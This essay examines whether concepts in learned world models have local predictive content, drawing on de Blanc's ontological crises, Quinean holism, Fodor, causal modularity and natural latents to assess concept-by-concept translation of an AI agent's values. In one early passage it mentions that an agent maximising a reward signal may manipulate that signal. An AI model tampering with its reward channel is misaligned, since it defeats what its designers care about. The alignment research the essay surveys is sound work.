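# Do learned world models give single concepts local predictive content? Evidence from neural networks on the holist objection to value translation

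## The holist objection to translating values one concept at a time

A world model is the part of an agent or a neural network that represents the state of its environment and how that state changes, and that it uses to predict observations. In decision theory, an agent also has a utility function, which assigns each possible state of the world a number for how desirable it is. Whoever writes the utility function has to define it in terms of some set of concepts, and the obvious choice is the concepts in the agent's world model, such as rooms, temperatures and people. If the agent later replaces that model with a better one, the new model may predict more but contain no concept of a room or a temperature, and the old utility function then has nothing to apply to.

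One proposed remedy is to restate the agent's values concept by concept. For each concept in its utility function, the agent searches the new model for a counterpart that predicts the same things. Confirmation holism, a view in the philosophy of science, seems to rule this out. Holists hold that hypotheses can be tested only in groups, because each yields predictions only together with others. If a single concept predicts nothing by itself, the agent has no predictions to match. Philosophers argued about this for most of the twentieth century without being able to inspect a working world model. Researchers can now do that with trained neural networks, so the dispute has become partly empirical.

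### De Blanc's map between whole models

The term "ontological crisis" for the agent's predicament comes from *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), which uses "ontology" to mean a world model. The paper's example is an agent with a classical physics model whose goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. The agent defines temperature by the motion of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not basic and may not appear at all, its goal no longer refers to anything.

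A simple way to avoid the problem is to define utility over the agent's raw inputs, which stay the same whatever model the agent adopts. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised universal agent, does this by maximising what arrives on a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about changes in the world, the reward signal only stands in for those changes, and the agent may try to manipulate the signal.

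De Blanc's proposal covers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state, and each state determines the probabilities of what the agent senses. The proposal is to find a map from the new model's states to the old model's states. This map can be probabilistic, so a new state might correspond 70% to one old state and 30% to another. The new state's utility is then the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by those percentages.

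De Blanc chooses a pair of maps, one in each direction, so that each model can approximate the other's predictions. Translating a state from the new model into the old one, predicting an action's result there, and translating that result back should give nearly the same answer as predicting directly in the new model. The same should hold in the opposite direction, and the two models should also agree, after translation, on what the agent will sense. De Blanc measures each mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and has a program search for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

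In the worked example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. After ten runs of the search, the best map sent each end of the new corridor to the matching end of the old one, and split the new middle square almost evenly between the two old inner squares. The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, which is what most people would want.

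The map comes from comparing entire state spaces. Squares are not matched one at a time, because changing the partner of one square changes how well all the others fit. The corridor shows why this could matter. The right end has a unique sensor reading, so an agent could find its counterpart from that reading alone. The two inner squares of the old corridor give the same reading. They differ in where a step left or right leads, which depends on the rest of the model. If the goal had been to stand on the second square from the left, the same map would have given full utility to the second new square and about half to the middle one, with no sensor reading to confirm that this was right.

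De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it is not computationally tractable for large models. A model with thirty yes-or-no variables has about a billion states, and a map between two such models needs about a billion billion entries. A utility function may use only a few of those variables, and translating only those would take far less computation. Each old concept would be matched to a new one with the same predictive content, meaning the same effect on predicted observations when the concept changes and the rest of the model stays fixed. The holist says that this concept-by-concept translation cannot be done.

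### The objection in steps

The basic point goes back to the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who wrote early in the twentieth century that a physicist can never test an isolated hypothesis, only a whole group of them (quoted in Dietrich and Honenberger, 2020, *Duhem's problem revisited*). If a prediction fails, the physicist learns that something in the group is wrong, but not what. For example, the claim that a bath is at 40 degrees implies nothing about what anyone will see unless we also assume that a thermometer is in the water, that it works, and that it has had time to settle. Philosophers call these auxiliary assumptions.

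In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) extended the point from physics to all belief, arguing that statements about the external world meet experience "not individually but only as a corporate body". In Quine's account, Locke and Hume wanted to trace each term back to sense experience. Later empiricists, helped by Bertrand Russell's work on defining expressions in context, took the full statement as the unit of meaning instead. Quine holds that even the statement is too small and that "the unit of empirical significance is the whole of science". By that standard, concept-by-concept translation goes back to the term, which is the smallest of these units and the first that empiricists gave up.

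Put against value translation, the argument runs:

1. A hypothesis yields predictions about observations only together with auxiliary assumptions.
2. So a hypothesis taken singly has no predictive content. Neither has a concept, since a concept bears on observation only through the hypotheses in which it occurs.
3. The content of a concept is its predictive content.
4. So a single concept has no content of its own.
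5. Concept-by-concept translation pairs concepts that have the same content.
6. So it has nothing to pair.

The claim that content is predictive content goes beyond Duhem and Quine's observations about testing. It is a form of verificationism, the doctrine that what a sentence means is how one would confirm it. Block's *Holism* (1998) sets out the argument that if meaning is confirmation and confirmation is holistic, then meaning is holistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) gives the same argument and lists other theories that lead to meaning holism, such as the view that a word's meaning is its role in inference. Someone who rejects verificationism can accept everything Duhem said and still hold that a single word has a settled meaning, perhaps because of what in the world causes people to use it.

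Rejecting the verificationist premise does little to help defenders of concept-by-concept translation who match concepts by what they predict, because their method relies on that premise. They could match concepts by their causes instead, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports that no causal theory has convincingly separated correct uses of a word from mistaken ones. An agent with a new world model would face the same problem.

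The weaker step in the objection is the inference from "only together with auxiliary assumptions" to "none of its own". The inference fails in a model that predicts a room's temperature as 15 degrees, plus 5 if the heater is on, minus 4 if the window is open. Duhem is right that you can't predict the temperature from the heater alone, because you also need to know about the window, but switching the heater on adds 5 degrees whether the window is open or closed. The inference holds for a staircase light with a switch at the top and another at the bottom. Flipping the bottom switch always changes the light, but whether it goes on or off depends on the top switch. If you have no idea how the top switch is set, knowing the position of the bottom one doesn't help you predict whether the light is on.

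Both models satisfy the premise about auxiliary assumptions, but only the staircase supports the holist's conclusion. A concept like the heater has approximately local content because its effect on predictions depends on few other concepts and changes little when the rest of the model varies. The logic of testing therefore leaves open whether a given concept is more like the heater or the switch. Concepts differ by degree in how local their content is, and that degree can be measured.

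A holist can reply that the example depends on holding the rest of the old model fixed, while the rest of the new model is different. That seems right. For the heater to carry over, the new model must also contain something that adds about 5 degrees across its own range of circumstances. Locality inside the old model doesn't guarantee that, although work on natural latents (variables that make several observables conditionally independent and can be recovered from any one of them) aims to establish when two models must share a variable.

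Quine grants that some statements are especially "germane" to particular experiences. If observations on Elm Street contradicted the statement that there are brick houses there, people would revise that statement and a few related ones, and leave physics and logic alone. Quine treats this as a loose association that reflects which statement we would in practice choose to give up. Still, it means that some concepts are more closely tied to experience than others, and a utility function about brick houses would presumably be easier to translate than one about well-being.

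The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that the facts that determine our meanings might all be interconnected even if the meanings themselves are not. Holism about meaning follows only if every change in those facts changes meaning, and that needs a separate argument. For example, adding a radiator to the model changes the total prediction but does not change the heater's contribution of 5 degrees.

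Taken strictly, holism implies that two people who differ in one belief differ in all their meanings, so nobody ever translates anything perfectly or even disagrees with anyone. Block and Gilbert Harman, both holists, responded by replacing sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity. Similarity may be enough for conversation, but it would be a poor defence of an agent that maximises a utility function, because the option that scores highest under a slightly wrong function can be far from the one that scores highest under the right function.

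### Fodor on belief and the whole mind

Jerry Fodor developed the same premise differently. *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) divides the mind into modular perceptual systems and non-modular central systems, which settle what to believe. A module in Fodor's sense is informationally encapsulated, meaning that while it works it can draw only on its input and its own store of information. The standard evidence is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines still look unequal after you have measured them and know they are equal.

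Belief is different, on Fodor's account, because it works like scientific confirmation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) describes his argument that belief fixation is both "isotropic" and "Quinean". It is isotropic because anything a person knows could turn out to be relevant to anything else. In Fodor's phrase, "our botany constrains our astronomy", if only we could find the connection. It is Quinean because how well supported a belief is depends on properties of the whole belief system, such as simplicity. No encapsulated system could work that way, so the systems that fix belief cannot be modules, which are encapsulated. Fodor was pessimistic about how much anyone would ever understand of higher thought, because he held that science needs parts that behave in isolation roughly as they behave in place, and that central cognition has no such parts.

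This argument is about how beliefs get revised, but value translation depends on what a concept predicts once the model is in place. A discovery in botany might in principle overturn some piece of astronomy, yet an astronomer can compute tonight's position of Mars without knowing any botany. Similarly, even if the argument holds for minds in general, a learning process that uses all available information might build a world model whose parts barely interact, so its concepts could still be separable.

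Fodor's account of relevance also depends heavily on the word "could". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes, in discussing a related argument, that a system may have access to an entire database without ever consulting most of it. In *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1985) distinguishes three arrangements for perception, in which none, some or all of a person's background knowledge is available, and takes the persistence of illusions as evidence for the middle one. Similarly, if a concept has approximately local content, its predictions draw on some background knowledge but not all of it.

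Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued for an atomistic view of meaning, in which each concept has its content independently of the others. Fodor was one of the best-known defenders of holism about belief, so his refusal to take the verificationist step to holism about meaning is good evidence that the step is optional.

### Two replies from the philosophy of science

Philosophers have tried to show that evidence can single out one hypothesis in a group. Clark Glymour's *Theory and Evidence* (1980) proposed "bootstrap" testing, which uses the data and some parts of a theory to calculate the values of the quantities in another part, then checks whether those values fit that part. The test also requires that the data could have produced values that did not fit. A review of the book summarises confirmation on this account as a three-way relation in which evidence supports a hypothesis with respect to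 a theory.

Suppose a theory contains two laws: the length of a mercury column is proportional to temperature, and so is the pressure of a gas in a sealed flask. Nobody observes temperature directly, but the mercury law lets you calculate it from the measured length. With two pairs of length and pressure measurements, you can then check whether pressure rises in proportion to temperature. If it does, the gas law has passed a test it could have failed, but an unrelated law in the same theory, such as one about magnets, gains no support.

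According to Christensen (1983), Glymour's account is attractive because it rejects Quine's holism about confirmation without relying on a distinction between statements true by meaning alone and statements that depend on the world. Christensen also produced counterexamples in which Glymour's formal definition counted evidence as confirming hypotheses it did not support. Glymour added a principle to block them, but the dispute continued over whether the repaired definition captures relevance.

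The holist has a simpler answer, which the thermometer illustrates. The measurements show only that pressure and length keep a constant ratio. If we replace temperature throughout by its square and adjust both laws to match, every prediction stays the same. The data therefore test the two laws together and don't fix the scale of the quantity that links them. Bootstrapping is still useful because it excludes the magnets, which narrows what the evidence tests from the whole of science to two laws. But it doesn't let the evidence test either law alone.

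Bayesians divide the blame by calculation. Sober (2004) lists Jon Dorling's 1979 paper and the 1989 textbook by Colin Howson and Peter Urbach among the main treatments. Go back to the bath. You are 90% sure that it is at 40 degrees and 70% sure that the thermometer works, and you take these to be independent. The thermometer then shows 25. That cannot happen if both beliefs are true; suppose that it has a one-in-ten chance in each of the other three cases. The remaining probabilities are:

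- right temperature, broken thermometer: 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.027
- wrong temperature, working thermometer: 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.007
- wrong temperature, broken thermometer: 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.003

They add up to 0.037. The reading lowers your confidence in the temperature from 90% to 0.027/0.037, or about 73%. It lowers your confidence in the thermometer, another member of the group, much more, from 70% to about 19%.

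If the starting probabilities are swapped, however, the belief that the thermometer is reliable keeps most of its credibility and the belief about the temperature loses it. The reading gives no reason to prefer either set of starting probabilities. They come from everything else you believe, so the holist will say that the rest of the web of belief has returned as prior probabilities. Mayo, who is not sympathetic to holism, makes a similar complaint in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, that the Bayesian reconstruction does not tell us which hypothesis ought to be blamed. Mayo adds that scientists often do solve such problems.

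The Bayesian apparatus is useful for value translation, although it wasn't intended for that. It lets you average a hypothesis's predictions over everything else that might be true, weighted by how likely each alternative is, so that the hypothesis has predictions of its own. For the heater, the average is informative. For the staircase switch, the average is an even chance of light or dark if the other switch is equally likely to be up or down, so the switch's position alone tells you nothing about the light. Averaging doesn't remove a concept's dependence on other concepts, but it shows how much of the concept's content remains when you don't know the rest.

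Two more recent papers differ over holism. Dethier (2019), in *How to do Things With Theory*, argues that Duhem misdescribed auxiliary assumptions. Scientists use them as tools, which need to be reliable, and do not need them as true premises in an argument. If so, relying on a thermometer is more like using a ruler than testing a second hypothesis. Boge, in *Rethinking Holism and Underdetermination*, defends a holism that needs no auxiliary assumptions. Maxwell's equations make claims about what currents and fields are and about how they relate, and Boge argues that the support for either kind of claim depends on the support for the other. Testing the instruments separately would not remove this dependence, because it is within the hypothesis. Boge also responds to the objection that we should trust whatever survives from one theory to the next. On this holist view, survival may count as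 evidence, but it is evidence about the history of theories, and no observation has tested the surviving part by itself.

### Neurons, activations and directions

These arguments don't establish how entangled the concepts in an actual world model are. Trained neural networks are cases we can examine, and describing them requires defining a few terms.

A neuron in an artificial network multiplies each of its inputs by a learned number, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The output is the neuron's activation. A layer of 1,000 neurons produces 1,000 activations for each input, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with 1,000 dimensions. A direction in that space assigns a fixed weight to each neuron, such as 2 for one, −1 for another, and 0 for the rest. A single neuron corresponds to a direction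 in which only that neuron has a nonzero weight. The point's position along a direction is a single number, which may track a property of the input such as the presence of fur.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Chris Olah and colleagues described one in 2020 that responds to cats' eyes and whiskers, to furry legs and to the shiny fronts of cars. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more properties than a layer has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Three properties can share two neurons if their directions point 120 degrees apart. When one property is present, the reading is 1 along its own direction and −½ along the other two, and a function that turns negative numbers into zero removes the false readings. When two are present, the reading for each is only ½. The arrangement therefore works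 best for properties that rarely occur together.

### Where a concept sits, what it does and what it depends on

Researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside a network and for something in the world that the network responds to. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* finds both uses within individual well-known papers, and separates them with a distinction from the philosophy of mind. The vehicle of a representation is the internal state that does the representing, such as a neuron's activation or a direction. The content is what that state represents, such as fur. Whether a network represents fur or merely fluffy texture is therefore a question about content, while how it represents fur is a question about vehicles.

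One can ask where in the network a concept is located, what changes when an experimenter sets the relevant activation to a new value or removes it, and how many other concepts the concept's predictions depend on. The holist's objection concerns only the last question.

Whether a network stores a concept in a single neuron or in superposition is not in itself evidence for or against holism. In the staircase light example, a network might devote exactly one neuron to the bottom switch. An experimenter could easily find that neuron, and changing its activation would flip the predicted light every time, but whether the flip turned the light on or off would depend completely on the top switch. The network might represent the heater as one direction across all 1,000 neurons of a layer, and the heater could still add 5 degrees to the predicted temperature in every circumstance.

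Fodor does give one reason to link location with dependence. He expected the brain to show little correspondence between place and function where every process has access to all the information, because such correspondence tends to go with limits on the flow of information. If so, finding concepts in definite places would count somewhat against a thoroughly global system. But this is an assumption about how brains tend to be organised, and the one-neuron switch shows that it can fail.

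Altering a concept gets closer to answering the holist's question, provided the experimenter repeats the alteration while varying the other concepts. A single alteration shows the concept's effect under only one combination of the other concepts' values, so it can't show which of them the effect depends on. Thirty other yes-or-no concepts have about a billion combinations, so experimenters have to sample, and a sample can miss the one combination in which the concept has a different effect.

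## What causal modularity implies about a single variable

An experimenter doesn't have to search a billion combinations if the world model's structure shows in advance which other concepts can matter. Causal models have that kind of structure. A structural causal model consists of variables and, for each one, an equation that gives its value in terms of its direct causes, or parents. Drawing an arrow from each parent to the variable it affects turns the equations into a graph. In the gas grill example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), the flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if someone presses it, 0 if not). How well the meat cooks equals the flame times the meat's position (1 if it is on the grill, 0 if not).

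Where causes only make their effects more or less likely, a table of probabilities replaces each equation, with one entry for each combination of the parents' values. The probability of a complete state of the world is the product of one number from each table:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | parents of v₁) × … × P(vₙ | parents of vₙ)

You can factorise any probability distribution in this way, with the variables in any order, so the formula alone carries no causal information. The causal information comes from assuming that intervening on a variable replaces its own equation or table and leaves all the others unchanged. This assumption is called causal modularity, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl made it central to the subject. If you pour kerosene into the grill and light it, you set the flame directly, and the meat responds to the flame as before. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents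 learn causal world models*, distinguish hard interventions, which fix a variable at one value, from soft ones, which give it a new table and perhaps new parents.

Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, defended the closely related principle that once you know a variable's direct causes, only its effects tell you more about it. They argued that anyone who thinks of causes as means of manipulating their effects is already committed to this. Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues adopted a similar idea, the principle of independent causal mechanisms, as a working assumption for machine learning. Under this principle, the tables carry no information about one another, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in another.

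In such a model a variable appears only in its own table and in those of its children, the variables it directly affects. The other variables in those tables are its parents, its children and its children's other parents, which make up its Markov blanket. If you know the values of everything in the blanket, nothing else in the model helps you predict the variable, because tables that don't contain the variable contribute the same factor whatever its value, and that factor cancels out.

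The children's other parents matter most to the holist's question because they alone determine how much a child responds when the variable changes. Effects further along the graph can depend on other variables too. How much the igniter changes the meat depends on the gas level, which is in the igniter's blanket, but also on whether the meat is on the grill, which is outside it. So the blanket limits what each step of a prediction depends on, but a long chain can add new dependencies at every step. The limit is also of little use for a variable whose children have hundreds of other parents.

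### Rain, a sprinkler and a barometer

Suppose that rain and a sprinkler both wet the grass, and that a barometer responds to the weather. "Rain" here means rainy weather, including low pressure, so that the barometer reading counts as one of its effects. The sprinkler runs on a timer, regardless of the weather.

| | Sprinkler off | Sprinkler on |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of wet grass without rain | 0.05 | 0.90 |
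| Chance of wet grass with rain | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| **Difference rain makes to the grass** | **85 points** | **9 points** |
| Chance of a low barometer without rain | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Chance of a low barometer with rain | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| **Difference rain makes to the barometer** | **60 points** | **60 points** |

A single concept can therefore have local content for one observation but not for another. Predictions about the grass do need an auxiliary assumption, as the holist premise holds, but only one about the sprinkler. The shift in the prediction about the barometer is the same whether or not the sprinkler is on.

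To measure this, take the effect of rain on an observation in each state of the rest of the model, and weight each state by its probability. Then divide the square of the average effect by the average of the squared effects:

locality = (average effect)² / average of (effect²)

The score is 1 if the effect is the same everywhere and 0 if the effects cancel out. The barometer scores 1. The staircase light scores 0 if the other switch is equally likely to be up or down. If the sprinkler runs one day in five, rain shifts the chance of wet grass by 69.8 percentage points on average, and the score is 0.84.

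Rare exceptions can barely affect an average, yet an agent maximising a utility function might steer towards those states. The full range therefore matters too, and it is 76 points for the grass and zero for the barometer.

Now reset the timer so that the sprinkler runs four days in five, and suppose that it rains on 30% of days.

| | One day in five | Four days in five |
|---|---|---|
| Table for rain | 0.30 | 0.30 |
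| Table for the sprinkler | 0.20 | **0.80** |
| Table for the grass | as above | same |
| Table for the barometer | as above | same |
| Average effect of rain on the grass | 69.8 points | 24.2 points |
| Locality of that effect | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Chance that it rained, given wet grass | 0.64 | 0.36 |

Of the model's tables, only the sprinkler's changes. The last three rows each follow from several tables together, and all three change. Someone who sees a wet lawn should now draw a different conclusion about the weather, although rain wets grass exactly as it did before.

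A rain sensor would have a larger effect. If the sprinkler ran whenever the weather was dry and never in the rain, the grass would be wet with probability 0.90 in either case, so rain would make no overall difference to whether the grass was wet. Even this change requires a new table only for the sprinkler, which now has rain as a parent.

An agent that matched concepts by their average effects might reject the right counterpart. If the sprinkler ran one day in five when the agent learned its old model and four days in five when it learned the new one, rain's average effect would be 70 points in the old model and 24 in the new one. Comparing the grass tables entry by entry would show a perfect match, but only after the agent had also matched the sprinkler. Here the agent has to translate rain and the sprinkler together, which is more than one concept but could be far less than a whole model.

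People can change one mechanism in response to a change in another. A gardener who notices that the climate is getting drier will lengthen the sprinkler's schedule, so a change in the table for rain leads to a change in the table for the sprinkler. Richens and Everitt note that assuming independent mechanisms means assuming that no agents took part in generating the data. This is a large exception, because many of the things a utility function might mention involve people. In the gardener's case, adding long-run rainfall to the model as a parent of the sprinkler would make the mechanisms independent again, but the model would need more arrows.

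### What capable agents must have learned

Richens and Everitt prove that an agent able to cope with enough changes like the new timer must have learned a causal model. Their agent observes part of its environment and makes one decision that does not alter the environment, as in diagnosing a patient but not in steering a robot. The best decision must depend on the probabilities in the environment. The agent must also do nearly as well as possible after every local intervention, which changes a variable without reference to any other, and after every random mixture of such interventions. The agent knows which intervention has happened but cannot retrain.

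Under these assumptions, an optimal agent's decisions determine the graph and the tables for all variables that influence its utility, except in a negligible set of finely tuned environments. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal performance, the errors in the recovered tables grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing from the recovered graph.

The proof uses the points at which the best decision changes. Suppose an agent earns a point for guessing correctly whether the grass is wet. An experimenter keeps the rain and the sprinkler off, but soaks the grass with a bucket on a known share of days, picked at random. A good guesser switches from "dry" to "wet" when that share reaches 47.4%, because the chance of wet grass is then 0.474 + 0.526 × 0.05, or about 0.5. Anyone who sees where the switch happens can calculate the 0.05 in the grass table. The theorem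 does not guarantee the same for the barometer, which does not affect the payoff.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. The environment has finitely many states, the agent sees all of them and can get from any one to any other, and the transition probabilities stay constant. For every goal made up of at most n successive subgoals, with n greater than 1, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its policy then determines each transition probability P to within

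√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With 101 subgoals, a δ of 0.1 and a true probability of 0.9, the error is at most about 4.5 percentage points. The method again looks for a switching point. For example, an agent might have to commit in advance to either at most k successes in n attempts at some transition or more than k. The k at which its choice changes indicates how likely it takes a success to be. The result doesn't extend to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues construct one that behaves optimally whatever the transition probabilities are, so they can't be inferred from its behaviour.

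Both theorems recover a model from what the agent does, without looking at its internal states, so neither implies that the agent keeps a separate table for each variable. Richens and Everitt call the policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that you could calculate the same things from either. Richens and colleagues add that their result doesn't establish that the agent uses the model, for planning or anything else.

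In the garden example, the four small tables contain eight numbers in total. One big table of the probabilities of all 16 combinations of rain, sprinkler, grass and barometer gives the same predictions. Resetting the timer changes one number in the small tables and all 16 in the big one. An agent could satisfy the theorems with the big table if another part of the agent worked out how to adjust the table after each intervention. The agent would have all the causal information, but no part of it would correspond to rain alone.

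Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, extends the 2025 result to agents that do well only on average, act partly at random and see only part of their environment. One corollary concerns "informational modularity". If an agent's tests fall into separate blocks, its memory has to preserve the distinctions that each block requires. The proof applies to the memory as a whole and doesn't assign any block to a part of it, so it doesn't show that storage is modular. Nayebi also shows that two agents that do well on the same tests, and keep no unnecessary distinctions, have memories that match up to an invertible recoding, which can completely scramble the individual variables.

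A better reason to expect modular storage is that it takes far fewer numbers. Thirty yes-or-no variables with at most three parents each take no more than 240 numbers in separate tables, compared with over a billion in one joint table. No agent could learn a billion probabilities one by one. But a joint table might also be compressed in ways that don't divide it by variable, so experiments are needed to determine whether real networks are modular.

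### Cartwright's toaster

Nancy Cartwright denies that causal systems are modular in general. Modularity can mean that a similar system could exist with one law replaced. It can also mean that each effect has its own separate cause, which could set it to any value regardless of the other effects. In *Modularity*, Cartwright (2001) argues mainly against the second claim. In a toaster, for example, the movement of a lever pushes up the rack and breaks the circuit. Because the rack is bolted to the lever, the rack cannot move separately while the toaster is working normally.

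Daniel Hausman defends modularity by arguing that effects with the same obvious cause still differ in their background conditions and in what might disturb them. The toaster's bolt, for example, matters to the rack but not to the circuit. Cartwright replies that the bolt is part of what makes the device the toaster it is, not one of the causes at work inside it. Disturbances don't help Hausman either, because they often destroy the link between cause and effect, whereas modularity requires something that adjusts the effect. Cartwright adds that if universal modularity were true, nobody could build a bomb that was impossible to defuse.

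Hausman and Woodward (2004) accepted in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* that Cartwright had exposed gaps in their argument, and they rebuilt it. Cartwright (2006) replied in *From metaphysics to method* that the proof was invalid. On her reading, its premise is only that a relation is causal if it passes a certain kind of test, and this does not require that people can manipulate effects through their causes.

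I​t seems to me that value translation can do without the universal claim.

 

By the measure above, the lever has perfectly local content, because the rack follows it in every state of a working toaster. But the rack has no content apart from the lever. Nobody has seen one move without the other, so no data constrain what a model predicts for that case. An agent that valued the movement of racks but not of levers could not reliably translate that value, though an agent that valued finished toast could.

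Cartwright also points out that we can measure a cause's effect even if we can't change that cause on its own. Taking a medicine changes a patient's body and expectations, and both may affect recovery. Researchers give the control group a dummy treatment that raises the same expectations. Comparing the groups then removes the effect of expectations, so researchers don't need a way to give the medicine without raising them.

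### Different models that fit the same data

Even in a modular world, observations may not reveal what the modules are. In the original model, if it rains on 30% of days, the barometer reads low on 38% of all days. It rains on 63% of the days with a low reading and on 10% of the others. A second model with these numbers, but with an arrow from the barometer to rain, fits the observations equally well. In both models, a low reading is 60 points more likely when we see rain than when we see none. If someone made it rain, the chance of a low reading would rise by the same 60 points in the original model but would not change in the second.

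According to Kori and Russo's *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), passive observation can at best show which variables in a world model's causal graph are directly linked and where two unlinked variables share an effect. Rain and the sprinkler both wet the grass, so those two arrows can't be reversed, but the barometer's can. The graphs that observation can't distinguish all give each variable the same Markov blanket. The ambiguity therefore affects predictions about interventions, but not which variables a concept's observational predictions depend on.

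Hidden common causes are a more serious problem. Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, prove that a model that fits observations perfectly can still mispredict the results of an agent's own actions, and that more observations of the same kind won't remove the error. For example, a retail agent may learn that shipments follow payment updates, and then predict the wrong outcome when it changes a payment itself. They propose keeping a separate mechanism for each part of the system and connecting two parts only where acting on one has changed the other.

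All this assumes that the variables are given, but a network has to learn its own. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that unlabelled data alone can't identify the right ones. For any model with independent hidden variables, infinitely many others thoroughly mix those variables and fit the data equally well. According to *CausalWAM* (2026), a paper on models for controlling robots, recording an agent's actions as well does not help.

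A version of this works in the garden example. Suppose rain and the sprinkler are independent and each occurs on half of all days. A second model replaces rain with a variable called "odd", which is on when exactly one of the two occurs. "Odd" is also on half the time and independent of the sprinkler. Both models make the same predictions about the grass and the barometer, so no observation of either favours one model over the other. But "odd" raises the chance of a low barometer by 60 percentage points when the sprinkler is off and lowers it by 60 when the sprinkler is on, so the locality score falls from 1 to 0. This is the best argument for holism in the causal literature, because it makes locality depend on which variables a model uses and not on what it predicts.

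Further assumptions can rule out "odd". The original model needs three arrows from causes to observations, and the second needs four, because the barometer now depends on both hidden variables. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, prove that preferring fewer dependencies can be enough. Their theorem covers networks whose learned variables are a rotation of the true ones, so that each learned variable is a weighted mixture of several true ones. Choosing the rotation with the fewest dependencies recovers every true variable, apart from its order and sign, if no two variables affect exactly the same observations and no dependencies cancel out. By analogy, the garden meets the first condition only because of the barometer. Without it, rain and the sprinkler would both affect only the grass.

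Interventions can also help distinguish the two models. If rain becomes rarer, only one number changes in the original model, while in the second model "odd" and the sprinkler stop being independent. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) reports that, for linear models, one perfect intervention on each hidden variable is enough to identify them all and is necessary in the worst case.

The number of arrows is a property of the whole model, so a holist can correctly point out that the agent selects its local concepts by a global standard. This is close to what Fodor meant by calling belief Quinean. But translation needs the concepts to be local once the agent has them, however it chose them.

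How much this matters depends on which values are being translated. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) studies a method that trains a network to predict its own representation of the next observation, without reconstructing the image. If the hidden state follows a Gaussian distribution and meets some other conditions, the network recovers that state up to a rotation. Any objective that rotation leaves unchanged, such as minimizing the distance between the current state and a target state, then carries over unchanged. Objectives that concern one object don't carry over this way, because a learned variable can mix the positions of several objects. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a robot has to slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife, but changing a variable that mixes their positions would move both.

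The conditions are also easy to break. Klindt and colleagues found that recovery worked on data from a simulated robot arm when the arm's states were sampled evenly in all directions, but not when the arm was pursuing goals, because it then visited only a small part of the space of possible states. An agent that gathers its data while acting on its values would have the same problem.

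## Natural latents and when translation is guaranteed

The garden models with rain and with "odd" make the same predictions from different concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start from this kind of indeterminacy, which they associate with Quine. In practice, though, people seem to settle on the same everyday concepts without much instruction. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before they heard it. Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions under which an agent can be sure that another agent's model contains one of its concepts in some form, however that model is structured internally.

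### Two agents and a pair of observables

The two agents are called Alice and Bob. For value translation, Alice can stand for an agent's old model and Bob for the new one. They have two observables in common, X₁ and X₂, each of which can be a single reading or thousands. They agree on the probability of every combination of values that X₁ and X₂ can take. They may disagree about everything else, and their latents may be completely different.

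The conditions use entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.469 bits, because you can usually guess the result. Entropy is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over the possible outcomes, where p is the probability of each outcome. H(Y|X) is the entropy that Y still has, on average, once you know X, and is zero if X determines Y. The mutual information I(X;Y) is how much learning one variable lowers the entropy of the other, on average. It equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence (de Blanc's measure of mismatch) between the true joint distribution and one that treats the variables as independent.

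A latent Λ mediates between the observables if they are independent once you know it:

P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) × P(x₂ | λ)

The mediation error is I(X₁;X₂|Λ), the information the observables X₁ and X₂ still share when you know Λ. Both agents' latents must mediate, meaning each agent's latents account for all the dependence between X₁ and X₂.

A latent is redundant if you can work it out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. The redundancy errors are H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂). A natural latent meets both conditions.

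*A visual guide to natural latents* uses the example of a field of sunflowers and tulips. The sunflowers are yellow and mostly over 1.5 metres tall, and the tulips are red and under a metre. Height and colour are correlated across the field but not within either species, so species mediates between them. You can also tell a plant's species from either its height or its colour alone, so species is redundant. Two trivial latents show why both conditions are necessary. A constant is perfectly redundant but captures none of the correlation. A latent that records the exact height and colour of every plant mediates perfectly, but it isn't redundant because you can't work out a plant's exact height from its colour.

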